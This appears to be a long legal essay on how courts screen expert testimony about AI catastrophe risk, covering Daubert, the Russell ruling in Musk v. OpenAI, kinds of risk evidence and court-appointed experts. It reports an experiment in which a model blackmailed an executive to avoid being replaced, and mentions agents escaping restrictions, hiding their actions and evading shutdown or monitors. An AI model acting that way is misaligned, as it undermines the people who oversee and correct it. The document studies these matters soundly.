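*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience. A tire analyst wanted to testify that a defect had caused a blowout, based on a four-part test that no other expert seemed to use. The justices said that a judge may use any of the *Daubert* factors that suit the field, even for a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart. Experts must show the same "intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work. If an AI researcher gives a probability of extinction on the witness stand but avoids giving one in published papers, opposing counsel will ask the researcher to explain the difference.

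The latest revision took effect in December 2023. Many judges had been treating gaps in an expert's data as something for the jury to weigh, when the rule made adequate data a condition of testifying at all. The party that calls the expert must now show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that an early draft would also have barred experts from overstating their conclusions. The Justice Department opposed it, and other critics feared endless arguments over word choice. The committee settled for asking judges to check that the opinion itself stays within what the method supports. (A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply similar tests to evidence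 that machines generate without an expert, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the judiciary's AI project.)

### A reliable method can predict an unlikely harm

In a case about risk, "more likely than not" applies to the soundness of the expert's method, not to the probability of harm. A hydrologist with sixty years of river records might put the annual chance of a flood at 8%. If the judge is fairly sure that the hydrologist's method is sound, the judge should admit the testimony despite the low probability of a flood. The judge should exclude testimony that a flood is 90% likely if the expert bases it on a hunch.

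Judges also aren't supposed to exclude an expert's testimony because they doubt its conclusion. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022), a trial judge rejected a fire investigator's account of how a cabin burned down, partly because eyewitnesses contradicted it. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling because the expert's account should have been weighed against the eyewitnesses' at trial. The law of injunctions separately determines how likely a harm must be before a court will stop it.

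It is hard to show that any method of estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is reliable, because there are no past catastrophes to check it against. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They broke a reactor accident into steps, such as a pipe bursting and then a pump failing, and estimated the probability of each step from records of ordinary equipment. An AI expert could likewise make a separate estimate for each step, such as how often agents get past their restrictions and how often monitors miss it, and a judge could then examine each estimate. But the engineers had years of data on pipes and pumps, and there is no data on the last steps toward an AI catastrophe.

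### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a profit-seeking business. His AI safety expert was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years and wrote a widely used textbook on it. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell altogether. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI described him in its motion as a "prominent AI doomer" with "speculative" views, although its own chief executive had co-signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

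Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks.
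4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

The judge admitted the first three. OpenAI argued that they were irrelevant because Russell hadn't examined its safety practices, but she thought they could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also dismissed the third as Russell's "say-so". She answered that Russell had long experience in the field and had cited the huge private investments in AI. Her reasoning follows *Kumho* and is fairly generous to experts who rely on experience.

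She excluded the fourth for two reasons. The first was that Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which OpenAI called "unsourced hearsay that he hasn't analyzed himself". Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Judges distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Experts may rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, but they can't just repeat it. The second reason was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She thought this was true of unsupported extinction figures.

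Accounts differ on whether Russell himself estimated the probability of the risk. Local News Matters reported that at the 13 March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had "determined there was a 1 to 3 percent risk" each year over ten years. Musk's lawyers replied that they cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk exists. In her order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the cited probabilities. OpenAI's lawyer may have attributed to Russell a figure that Russell had only quoted.

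In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted an unusual estimate from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI complained that Wazzan had used no accepted method. She admitted the estimate because he had explained the four factors behind it, such as Musk's share of the early funding, and because valuing a startup in such novel circumstances was bound to require some invention. She wrote that the issue wasn't whether she agreed with him. The comparison with Russell isn't exact, since there is an established literature on valuing companies and no established one on estimating the odds of extinction. But the ruling suggests that a plaintiff would do better with an expert who builds an estimate and defends each step than with one who quotes other people's estimates.

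The argument resumed on 30 April, before the jury came in. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo thought the order barred only numerical estimates. His reading was reasonable, because the judge had objected to the fourth opinion "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". But she now said that Russell couldn't discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her explanation: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial.

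Stuart Russell testified as an expert in Musk's case against OpenAI on 4 May. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Russell, who was paid $5,000 an hour, told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. Russell did not tell the jurors about extinction, though Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone". According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), Russell's testimony "stopped short of answering the central legal question".

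None of it affected the outcome, because the jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was Gonzalez Rogers's, and she accepted the finding (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal (PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but a court hearing an appeal about deadlines may never consider Russell's testimony.

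Lawyers for OpenAI and other AI companies will probably cite the order against the next expert who predicts a catastrophe, but it gives them limited help. Gonzalez Rogers did not find that forecasts of AI catastrophe are inherently unreliable. Her first reason was that Russell was repeating estimates without adopting or analyzing them, which another expert could avoid. Her second was the effect on a jury, but her remarks in April were about a trial in which AI safety wasn't the claim, unlike the Florida and San Francisco cases. Her ruling also doesn't bind other judges, including those in state courts.

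### Testing a forecast of 1% to 3% a year

Suppose an expert adopted the figure that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell. If the annual risk is a constant *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^10. That is about 10% if the annual risk is 1%, and about 26% if it is 3%.

A judge would need to know how the expert defined "catastrophe" and what assumptions produced those numbers. "Catastrophe" might mean extinction or a million deaths. The expert might have assumed that companies carry on as they do now, or might have allowed for new laws and better safeguards. If the estimate already includes the effect of a government crackdown, it understates the risk without one. The range of 1% to 3% might reflect uncertainty about a constant annual risk, or it might mean that the annual risk rises from 1% to 3% as models improve. The expert would also have to explain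 why the range isn't 0.1% to 0.3%, which would reduce the ten-year risk to about 1% to 3%.

Waiting to see what happens would do little to show which forecast is right. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 74% if the true risk were 3% a year, and 99.9% if it were 0.01% a year. A judge who initially found the two estimates equally plausible would still give the 3% estimate a probability of about 42% after such a decade.

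An expert can make a forecast of disaster easier to test by tying it to smaller events. An expert who thinks AI agents will evade shutdown before they cause a disaster should also predict how often they will try to in testing, and whether that rate will rise with each generation of models. The judge could check those predictions within months. Correct predictions would support the expert's theory, but not any particular estimate of how likely evasion is to lead to disaster.

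### When there is no jury to protect

Evidence rules exist partly to keep juries from giving bad science too much weight. Rule 702 still applies in a bench trial, where there is no jury, but many judges apply it loosely there. One federal appeals court saw less need for a judge to screen expert testimony when he is "keeping the gate only for himself". Other courts disagree, and in 2020 the Third Circuit held that the judge in a bench trial was wrong to admit an appraiser's speculative testimony about how a pipeline affected the value of land.

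Rule 403 matters even less, since courts generally assume that a judge can hear upsetting evidence without letting emotion distort the decision. One of Gonzalez Rogers's two reasons would therefore matter little in a bench trial in San Francisco.

Courts also apply looser rules when a plaintiff seeks a preliminary order. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court observed that judges customarily decide such requests with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. The Ninth Circuit lets trial judges consider hearsay at that stage. State practice varies. A Florida judge who grants a temporary injunction after hearing both sides needs competent evidence for each element, so the state can't rely on its lawyers' descriptions of the danger.

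Looser screening gives a plaintiff with unusual evidence a better chance of a hearing, but it also exposes the judge to bad numbers. Judges have usually read a figure before they exclude it. In the experiment on damages for a lost arm, judges who knew of a $10 million settlement demand awarded more, although evidence rules generally forbid using such demands to set damages.

### The tests in California and Florida

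California's leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, which made a dental implant, sued the university for mishandling a clinical trial. In its best year it had earned about $101,000. Its expert calculated that without the university's mistakes it would have made from $200 million to more than $1 billion. He reasoned that Sargon was as innovative as the world's leading implant companies and would have grown to match them. The California Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that this forecast was speculation.

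Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it rests on material that experts can't reasonably rely on, if the material doesn't support the expert's reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge isn't supposed to choose between competing opinions. The companies in the San Francisco case will probably argue that the nonprofits' experts, like Sargon's, base an enormous projection on a small record. The nonprofits could answer that Sargon's expert had to show what would probably have happened, while theirs need to show only that a risk exists. California also still applies a general-acceptance test to new scientific techniques, which could be an obstacle for a plaintiff who relies on a novel method of testing AI.

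Another California decision, *People v. Sanchez* (2016), limits the hearsay that experts may repeat in court. They can describe general knowledge in their field even if they learned it from hearsay, but they can't present hearsay about the facts of the case as true unless other evidence proves those facts or a hearsay exception applies. An expert could therefore describe published research on AI agents, but the nonprofits would need logs or witnesses to prove what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

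Florida's legislature adopted the *Daubert* test in 2013. The state's supreme court at first refused to accept the change, then reversed itself in 2019. The statute, section 90.702, uses the three reliability requirements that Congress allowed into the federal rule in 2000, without the later "more likely than not" wording. In the preamble to the 2013 law, the legislators said they also meant to follow *Joiner* and *Kumho* and to end "pure opinion" testimony, in which experts rely only on their training and experience. A Florida judge might therefore be less willing than Gonzalez Rogers was to accept an opinion based on a long career.

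### Four kinds of evidence about AI risk

Lawyers for Florida and the nonprofits could base expert testimony on capability tests, incidents, surveys and the companies' own statements. These kinds of evidence vary greatly in how well they satisfy the *Daubert* factors.

| Evidence | Can others test it? | Is the error rate known? | Does the field accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes, with access to the model | Partly | Widely, though researchers dispute what the results mean |
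| Incidents | If the logs survive | Not without the total number of runs | As warning signs |
| Surveys of researchers | Others can repeat the survey but can't yet check the forecasts | Not for catastrophes | As a measure of opinion |
| Developers' reports and remarks | Reports in part, remarks hardly at all | Rarely | It depends on the report |

**Capability tests** are the easiest to defend. In March 2025 METR published a method that times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. The description is public, and the results come with margins of error. Models have since improved far beyond the ones in that paper, but a judge would be examining the method, and an expert who used it to show how capable a model is should pass. If the expert went on to say that a model which can work alone for a day will probably escape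 human control, that claim would have the analytical gap described in *Joiner*.

Tests of whether models misbehave come closer to the feared harm but are easier to attack. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed sixteen models in invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, so a defense lawyer could compare the result to the mice given massive doses of PCBs. The rate also changed sharply in a version where the model could reason about whether the situation was real. It blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test. The lawyer would add that Anthropic has since replaced the model. The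 experiment is good evidence that such behavior can occur, but it doesn't reliably show how often it will.

Reports of AI incidents resemble what doctors call case reports, which describe individual patients. In *Cavallo v. Star Enterprise* (1995), a toxicologist blamed jet fuel vapors for a woman's breathing trouble, relying on reports of other people who became ill after similar exposure. The judge excluded the testimony because such reports don't compare the rate of illness with its normal rate, rule out other causes or explain how the harm occurs. Similarly, a list of AI agents that broke their restrictions doesn't show how common such failures are unless we also know how many agents ran without trouble.

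It is even harder to argue from these incidents to a different and larger harm. The Ninth Circuit has ruled both ways on such arguments. It rejected an expert's argument that a fertility drug had caused one type of birth defect, which was based on evidence that the drug might cause other types. But it accepted a doctor's testimony linking collagen injections to lupus, even though no study had found that link, because studies showed that the injections made the body produce antibodies typical of lupus. An AI expert could likewise look for evidence of a shared mechanism in the Hugging Face breach. If the logs showed that agents had noticed a restriction, worked around it and hidden what they had done, the expert could argue that a loss of control would begin in the same way. If they showed that the agents had wandered through a badly configured network, the breach would be much weaker evidence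 of a risk of catastrophe.

**Surveys of researchers** are the most obvious source of numerical estimates of the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

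The wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecasts people give. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of other rare events for comparison. These were members of the public, and researchers might be more consistent, but a judge should ask how any survey worded its question.

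The institute also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. The median was 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. In 2025 the institute checked the predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Forecasters who had done well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others. This check is about the nearest thing to an error rate for such forecasts, and it doesn't help a judge choose between 3% and 0.38%.

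It's also unclear whose opinions should count. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. This idea is central to many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. A plaintiff could say that most AI researchers haven't studied the danger, and a defendant could reply that those who have studied it did so because they were already worried.

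Courts regularly admit surveys if someone who understands the method testifies about it, as in trademark cases about whether shoppers confuse two brands. But in those cases the shoppers' beliefs are themselves in dispute. A survey of AI researchers shows what they think, which is useful for the *Daubert* factor of general acceptance, but it doesn't make their estimates reliable. An expert who merely recited the 5% estimate from Grace's survey would face the same hearsay objection as Russell.

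**Developers' own words** are largely exempt from this screening. When a plaintiff uses a party's statement against it, the hearsay rule doesn't keep the statement out, and Rule 702 doesn't apply because nobody is offering the speaker as an expert. Amodei's 25% estimate would almost certainly fail the *Daubert* test if an expert offered it, but the nonprofits can probably introduce it as evidence easily. It should count only against Anthropic, so the judge would have to disregard it when considering Google or Meta.

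Warnings from other insiders are harder to use. Gonzalez Rogers excluded social media posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained the decision to leave. But she allowed two former board members' deposition testimony about an article in *The Economist*, because they had written it themselves and answered questions about it under oath. The 1,300 employees who signed the open letter might also have to answer questions under oath. In California, an ordinary employee's statement generally counts as the company's only if the employee had authority to speak for it.

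The hearsay rule also limits companies' use of their own safety reports. Anthropic's conclusion that its models pose a low risk is hearsay when Anthropic offers it, so one of the report's authors, or another qualified expert, would have to testify. The same goes for METR's agreement with that conclusion. In the Musk trial, Gonzalez Rogers wouldn't let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury that a prominent law firm had investigated Altman's dismissal, because OpenAI might have used the firm's reputation to strengthen its case without a proper examination of what the firm did.

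### Does screening favor whoever builds something new?

Critics of *Daubert* argue that it protects companies most when a danger is new. Plaintiffs have to prove that their expert's method is reliable, but there are few studies of a new danger and no error rates. If the judge excludes the expert, the case usually ends there. The company also often controls the data. In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), the law professor Margaret Berger argued that companies have little reason to study the risks of their own products if ignorance protects them in court. Michael Risinger's review of reported decisions, *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), found that defendants in civil cases won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts.

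Rule 702 also requires the same degree of reliability whether an expert is predicting a leaking roof or a global catastrophe. Justice Ryan, by contrast, would have required less proof of probability as the possible harm grew in the Wilsonville landfill case.

Courts have admitted expert evidence about dangers that are hard to study. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), a worker blamed benzene for a type of leukemia so rare that a decisive study was practically impossible. No single study proved the link, so the worker's expert combined several kinds of evidence and argued that benzene was the best explanation. The trial judge rejected the studies one by one. The First Circuit reversed, saying that the judge should have considered whether the studies together supported the conclusion. An expert on AI could combine capability tests, incidents and experiments in the same way, if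 the expert also addressed contrary evidence.

Defendants' experts have to pass the test too. In *United States v. Valencia-Lopez* (2020), a law enforcement officer testified that the chance of a drug cartel using a coerced courier was "almost nil". The Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge should not have allowed this, because nobody had shown how the officer's experience could justify such certainty. An AI company's expert who calls the risk of catastrophe negligible is open to the same objection. But if a judge excludes both Lee's 10% and Novak's 0.01%, the plaintiff will probably lose, because the plaintiff has to justify the injunction and no estimate is left to support it.

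The critics are therefore right about precise probabilities of catastrophe, which few experts could currently defend under *Daubert* or *Sargon*. But dropping the screening would not make those numbers any better, and it would leave judges unable to exclude even the most alarming or most reassuring figure an expert was willing to name. A plaintiff might do better to ask the expert for a more modest opinion, such as that a company's monitoring missed a certain share of escapes in tests, or that no one has a validated way of predicting how its next model will behave. Such an opinion is much easier to defend. It probably wouldn't justify halting an industry, but it might be enough for an order requiring independent testing before the company releases the model.

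## Experts appointed by the court

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts, or has excluded them, can appoint another one. American judges have long had this power but seldom use it. An independent expert could spare a judge from choosing between two hired researchers by their manner and credentials. But someone still has to find an expert both sides can accept and decide what to ask.

### From the first order to the last bill

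In federal court, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the procedure for appointing an expert. Either side can ask for one, or the judge can propose it. The judge may order the parties to "show cause" why the court should not appoint an expert, meaning that anyone who objects must explain why. The judge may also ask the parties for nominations but is free to choose someone else. The judge can appoint only someone who agrees to serve.

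The judge then tells the expert what to do, either in writing or at a conference that the parties can join. The expert must inform both sides of any findings. Each side can question the expert under oath before the trial, in a deposition. The judge or either party can call the expert to testify, and both parties can cross-examine, including the one that called the expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares that the judge sets, and the judge can later add the expense to the costs that the loser owes. The judge may tell a jury that the court appointed the expert. The parties can still call their own experts.

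The rule lets a judge appoint an expert whom nobody requested. That probably makes it a safer way to fill a gap in the evidence than Judge Chen's approach in the fluoride case, where he insisted on seeing a report that both sides had agreed to leave out.

The San Francisco suit would come under section 730 of California's Evidence Code, which lets a judge appoint experts to investigate, write a report and testify (Justia, *2025 California Code*, 2025). Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 732* adds that the judge or any party may call the expert, and that the parties may cross-examine if the judge does. Florida's evidence code has no matching section, but it lets a judge call witnesses. Some states restrict such appointments. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* generally forbids judges to choose their own experts on questions for a jury, but allows it on questions that the judge decides alone.

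Judges occasionally use a technical adviser instead, who explains the science to them and normally doesn't testify. Their power to do this comes from their inherent authority, which a court has without any statute or rule. The adviser could persuade the judge of something that neither side gets a chance to dispute. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court accepted the practice but expected it to be very rare.

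### How often judges appoint experts

Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, studied why judges so rarely use Rule 706. In 1988 they surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a separate question thought that appointed experts could help in at least some cases.

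The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty said that few cases call for a court-appointed expert. Thirty-nine mentioned their respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties choose the evidence. Fewer said that neutral experts are hard to find, that paying them is a problem, or that judges often discover just before trial that they need help.

Judges rarely decide against the advice of an expert they have appointed. Of 58 judges who described the outcome of a case, only two said that it was inconsistent with the expert's advice, and both had decided on legal grounds. The expert didn't necessarily determine the result in the other 56, since a few experts had only explained the technology, some cases settled, and 21 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one. Juries seem to follow appointed experts too.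 One judge who regularly appointed doctors in asbestos cases reported that the jury had agreed with the doctor in 13 of 16 cases.

One case in the survey resembles the AI suits more closely than most. The plaintiffs wanted to stop construction of a school for children with multiple disabilities because they believed the site was on an earthquake fault. Eminent experts on the two sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the matter. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't proved their claim, but he reopened the trial, appointed an expert and ordered the tests the expert recommended. The tests ruled out the danger, and he refused to stop construction. The expert only had to know which measurement would settle the argument, not forecast better than the other experts.

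Newer figures are similar. For *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding*, Jurs (2013) surveyed 118 state trial judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota, and 22% had appointed an expert. He also cites a 1998 survey in which 74% of federal judges said they would never consider appointing one. In his own survey, 77% gave concern about interfering with the adversarial system as a reason for not appointing experts, compared with 48% of those whom Cecil and Willging interviewed. Some of that increase may be because Jurs gave the judges a list of reasons, and people often tick reasons they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

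### Four advisers in Oregon

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many claimed that the silicone had harmed their immune systems and caused diseases such as lupus. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes how two federal judges used independent experts to examine that claim.

Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, had about seventy of the cases. In 1996 the manufacturers asked him to exclude the women's experts, and he wanted help deciding. He chose technical advisers rather than experts appointed under Rule 706, who would have become additional witnesses. To find the advisers, he enlisted his first cousin, Richard Jones, a biochemist and former acting president of the state's medical university. The lawyers didn't object.

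Richard Jones started with about 75 candidates. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists, who treat diseases of the joints and connective tissue, had disqualified themselves by endorsing a newspaper article that said implants did not cause such diseases. No local toxicologist was able and willing to serve. He eventually recruited an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist from Seattle and, after the main hearing, a biochemist.

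The hearing lasted four days, one for each field. The women's and manufacturers' experts explained their views and then took questions from the lawyers, the judge and the advisers. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996), Jones wrote that he believed the process was unique in federal practice. After the women's lawyers complained, he added some of the safeguards in Rule 706, including written instructions and a chance to question the advisers about their reports. This was awkward for the immunologist, who had agreed to serve after he told her he planned no such questioning.

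Jones asked the advisers five questions, including whether the experts' data were reliable and whether the data supported their conclusions. The advisers reported separately, about four months after he began appointing them. Three found little scientific support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought that the women's epidemiologists had generally reasoned as others in the field do, but Jones excluded them.

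He did so partly because the law required the women to prove that implants had probably caused their illnesses. None of the 16 epidemiological studies their experts relied on showed a large enough increase in risk to do that. Suppose a disease is 50% more common among women with implants. Of every 150 cases among those women, 100 would have happened anyway, so in any one case the implant is probably not the cause. Someone deciding whether to allow implants would still care about the other 50 cases. A judge asked to prevent a harm may therefore need different information from an expert than a judge asked to compensate for one.

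Jones suspended his decision until a national panel could report. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed what he had done.

### The national science panel

Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, was managing the early stages of about 27,000 implant cases from across the country. When one of the manufacturers suggested a panel of experts in 1994, he declined because he thought it would be expensive and the science was changing too fast. Two years later, the women's lawyers asked for a panel because they feared that local judges would exclude their experts one court at a time. The manufacturers now objected, but Pointer agreed and used Rule 706 so that the panel could record testimony for trials everywhere.

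A committee of six spent six months talking to hundreds of scientists. It excluded anyone who had studied implants, testified about them or taken a firm position on them. Candidates also had to complete a form about their finances, families and public statements. One had said by phone that he had no conflicts, but when he saw the form he admitted that six months earlier a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum to testify. All four scientists who eventually served had turned the job down at least once. They were Betty Diamond (immunology), Barbara Hulka (epidemiology), Nancy Kerkvliet (toxicology) and Peter Tugwell (rheumatology).

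Pointer asked the experts whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen certain diseases. He also asked whether qualified colleagues could legitimately disagree with their answer. The second question addresses a weakness of ordinary trials, where a judge hears two opinions and can't tell how common either is in the field.

The committee had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. The parties then sent more than 35 feet of documents, and the report took over two years. In November 1998 the panel found no reliable basis for saying that implants cause or worsen the diseases. Lawyers questioned the four scientists in February 1999, and again for eight days in April to make the videos.

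During this questioning, the women's lawyers learned that one panelist had been in contact with a manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identifies him as Tugwell and the company as Bristol-Myers Squibb, which said the contacts were proper and concerned arthritis treatments. According to Hooper and colleagues, the panelist had asked for money to support a conference unrelated to implants. Pointer refused to remove him, finding that the panelist's work was unbiased and that Pointer's own instructions about such contacts had been ambiguous.

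| | Jones's advisers | Pointer's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Help one judge decide what evidence to admit | Testify for trials across the country |
| Time | About 4 months | About 3 years |
| Cost | $76,000 | $940,000, plus at least $1.16 million for the panel's own lawyers |
| Who paid | The parties | Mostly the federal courts for the panel, and the parties for its lawyers |

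The panel influenced the litigation before any jury saw the videos, which editors were still working on in March 2001. Pointer thought the report had reduced what manufacturers paid to settle, because claims about diseases throughout the body had lost their value. Other judges cited the report when they excluded experts. One judge kept the panel's findings from a jury, which awarded $10 million, but he later overturned the verdict for lack of scientific evidence. A 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reached conclusions consistent with the panel's.

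A lawyer for the women complained that Pointer had let the panelists apply their own fields' standards of proof. Scientists usually want much more certainty than "more likely than not" before they say one thing causes another. A panel can therefore conclude that a claim lacks a reliable basis without concluding that it is probably false, and a judge in a hurry might miss the difference.

### An economist for *Oracle v. Google*

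Oracle sued Google for using parts of the Java software platform in Android, Google's phone operating system. In *Order Appointing Rule 706 Expert and Counsel* (2011), Judge William Alsup appointed James Kearl, an economist at Brigham Young University, as an expert on damages, not software. He also gave Kearl a lawyer who worked without pay. A later ruling, *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015), describes the two sides' views on damages as "extremely divergent" and says Kearl's job was to testify to the jury, not to advise the judge in confidence.

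Both companies then challenged parts of Kearl's report, and Alsup's *Order Regarding Daubert Motions Against Dr. James Kearl* granted some of their requests and denied others. In 2015, as the case headed for a second trial, Oracle wanted Kearl removed because he had since worked for Samsung, which makes Android phones. CIO's *Oracle cries foul over expert in Java case against Google* reports that Alsup warned Oracle's lawyer that finding a replacement would take 18 months. An expert who is neutral at the start of a case may take on new clients before it ends, and by then the judge may not have time to replace them. Google won in the Supreme Court in 2021, so no jury had to calculate the damages.

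Sidak (2013), who had served as a neutral economic expert himself, argues in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* that judges should use such experts, partly because so many business disputes depend on calculating damages. Neutral experts are well suited to this task because economists largely agree on the methods, even when they disagree about the inputs. Researchers who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe don't have agreed methods.

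### What can go wrong

One judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case", and their figures make the worry reasonable. But a judge who doesn't understand the science has to rely on someone, and an expert neither side hired is probably a better choice than the more polished of two hired experts. The parties can still cross-examine the appointed expert and call their own.

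The judge needs to notice when an appointed expert moves beyond the science. The appointed pathologist in the Reserve Mining case did so when he said that, as a physician, he didn't want a carcinogen in the environment. His statement was partly a view about how much risk people should accept, which was for the judge to decide.

Neutrality is also hard to guarantee. Judges described how they chose the expert in 66 appointments, and in 29 of those they used personal or professional contacts. Jones's cousin may have picked excellent advisers, but the women who lost had little reason to feel sure they were neutral. Pointer's committee was more careful, but that meant rejecting the scientists who knew most about implants.

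Appointing an expert also causes delay. Jones's four months would be quick for a trial but slow for a temporary injunction, since an AI company could train and release a new model in that time. If the judge halts development while the expert works, the plaintiffs get most of what they want before anyone has tested their evidence. If the judge does nothing, the expert may report on a system that the company no longer uses. The judge could reduce the problem with a limited order, for instance one requiring the company to keep its logs and notify the court before releasing a more capable model.

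Both groups of implant experts reviewed existing studies. Women had been getting implants for decades, so epidemiologists could compare their health with that of other women. If a judge put Pointer's question to a panel on AI, it would be whether existing research reliably shows that frontier models cause catastrophes. An honest panel would have to say no, however large or small the danger, because no such catastrophe has happened. If the judge asked instead whether research reliably shows that the next models will *not* cause a catastrophe, the panel would probably say no again, so the wording of the question would decide the case before the experts started work.

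### Who could serve in an AI case

If the judge in San Francisco used Pointer's form, candidates would have to disclose whether they or members of their households had ever worked for an interested party or taken research money from one, and whether they or anyone in their department had spoken publicly about the dispute. A "yes" wouldn't automatically disqualify anyone, but with five leading AI developers as defendants, a large share of the field would have to answer yes. Stuart Russell has testified for Musk against OpenAI and has warned about AI for years. A researcher who publicly dismisses such warnings would have the same problem. The form also counts potential plaintiffs as interested parties, which could include everyone if the alleged danger is human extinction.

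Pointer's committee looked for people who had the right skills but no history with the product. One person it chose knew the research on breast cancer but hadn't reviewed the studies of implants. For AI, the equivalent might be a computer security specialist who studies how intruders get out of restricted systems, or a statistician who has worked on aircraft failures. They could probably assess logs and monitoring well. They would be less useful for judging whether a model is hiding its aims, a question few people outside AI safety have studied.

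Some of the outside experts best placed to assess these dangers already work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the large banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR employees' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

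These arrangements give a court some idea of how much access an expert would need. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it had seen. An expert relying only on published papers would know far less.

But a bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to be there, while METR needs the companies' agreement. A company that disliked an assessor's testimony could decline to renew that agreement, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR now has such a relationship with two of the five defendants in San Francisco, so the plaintiffs could fairly object if the judge appointed one of its staff as a neutral expert.

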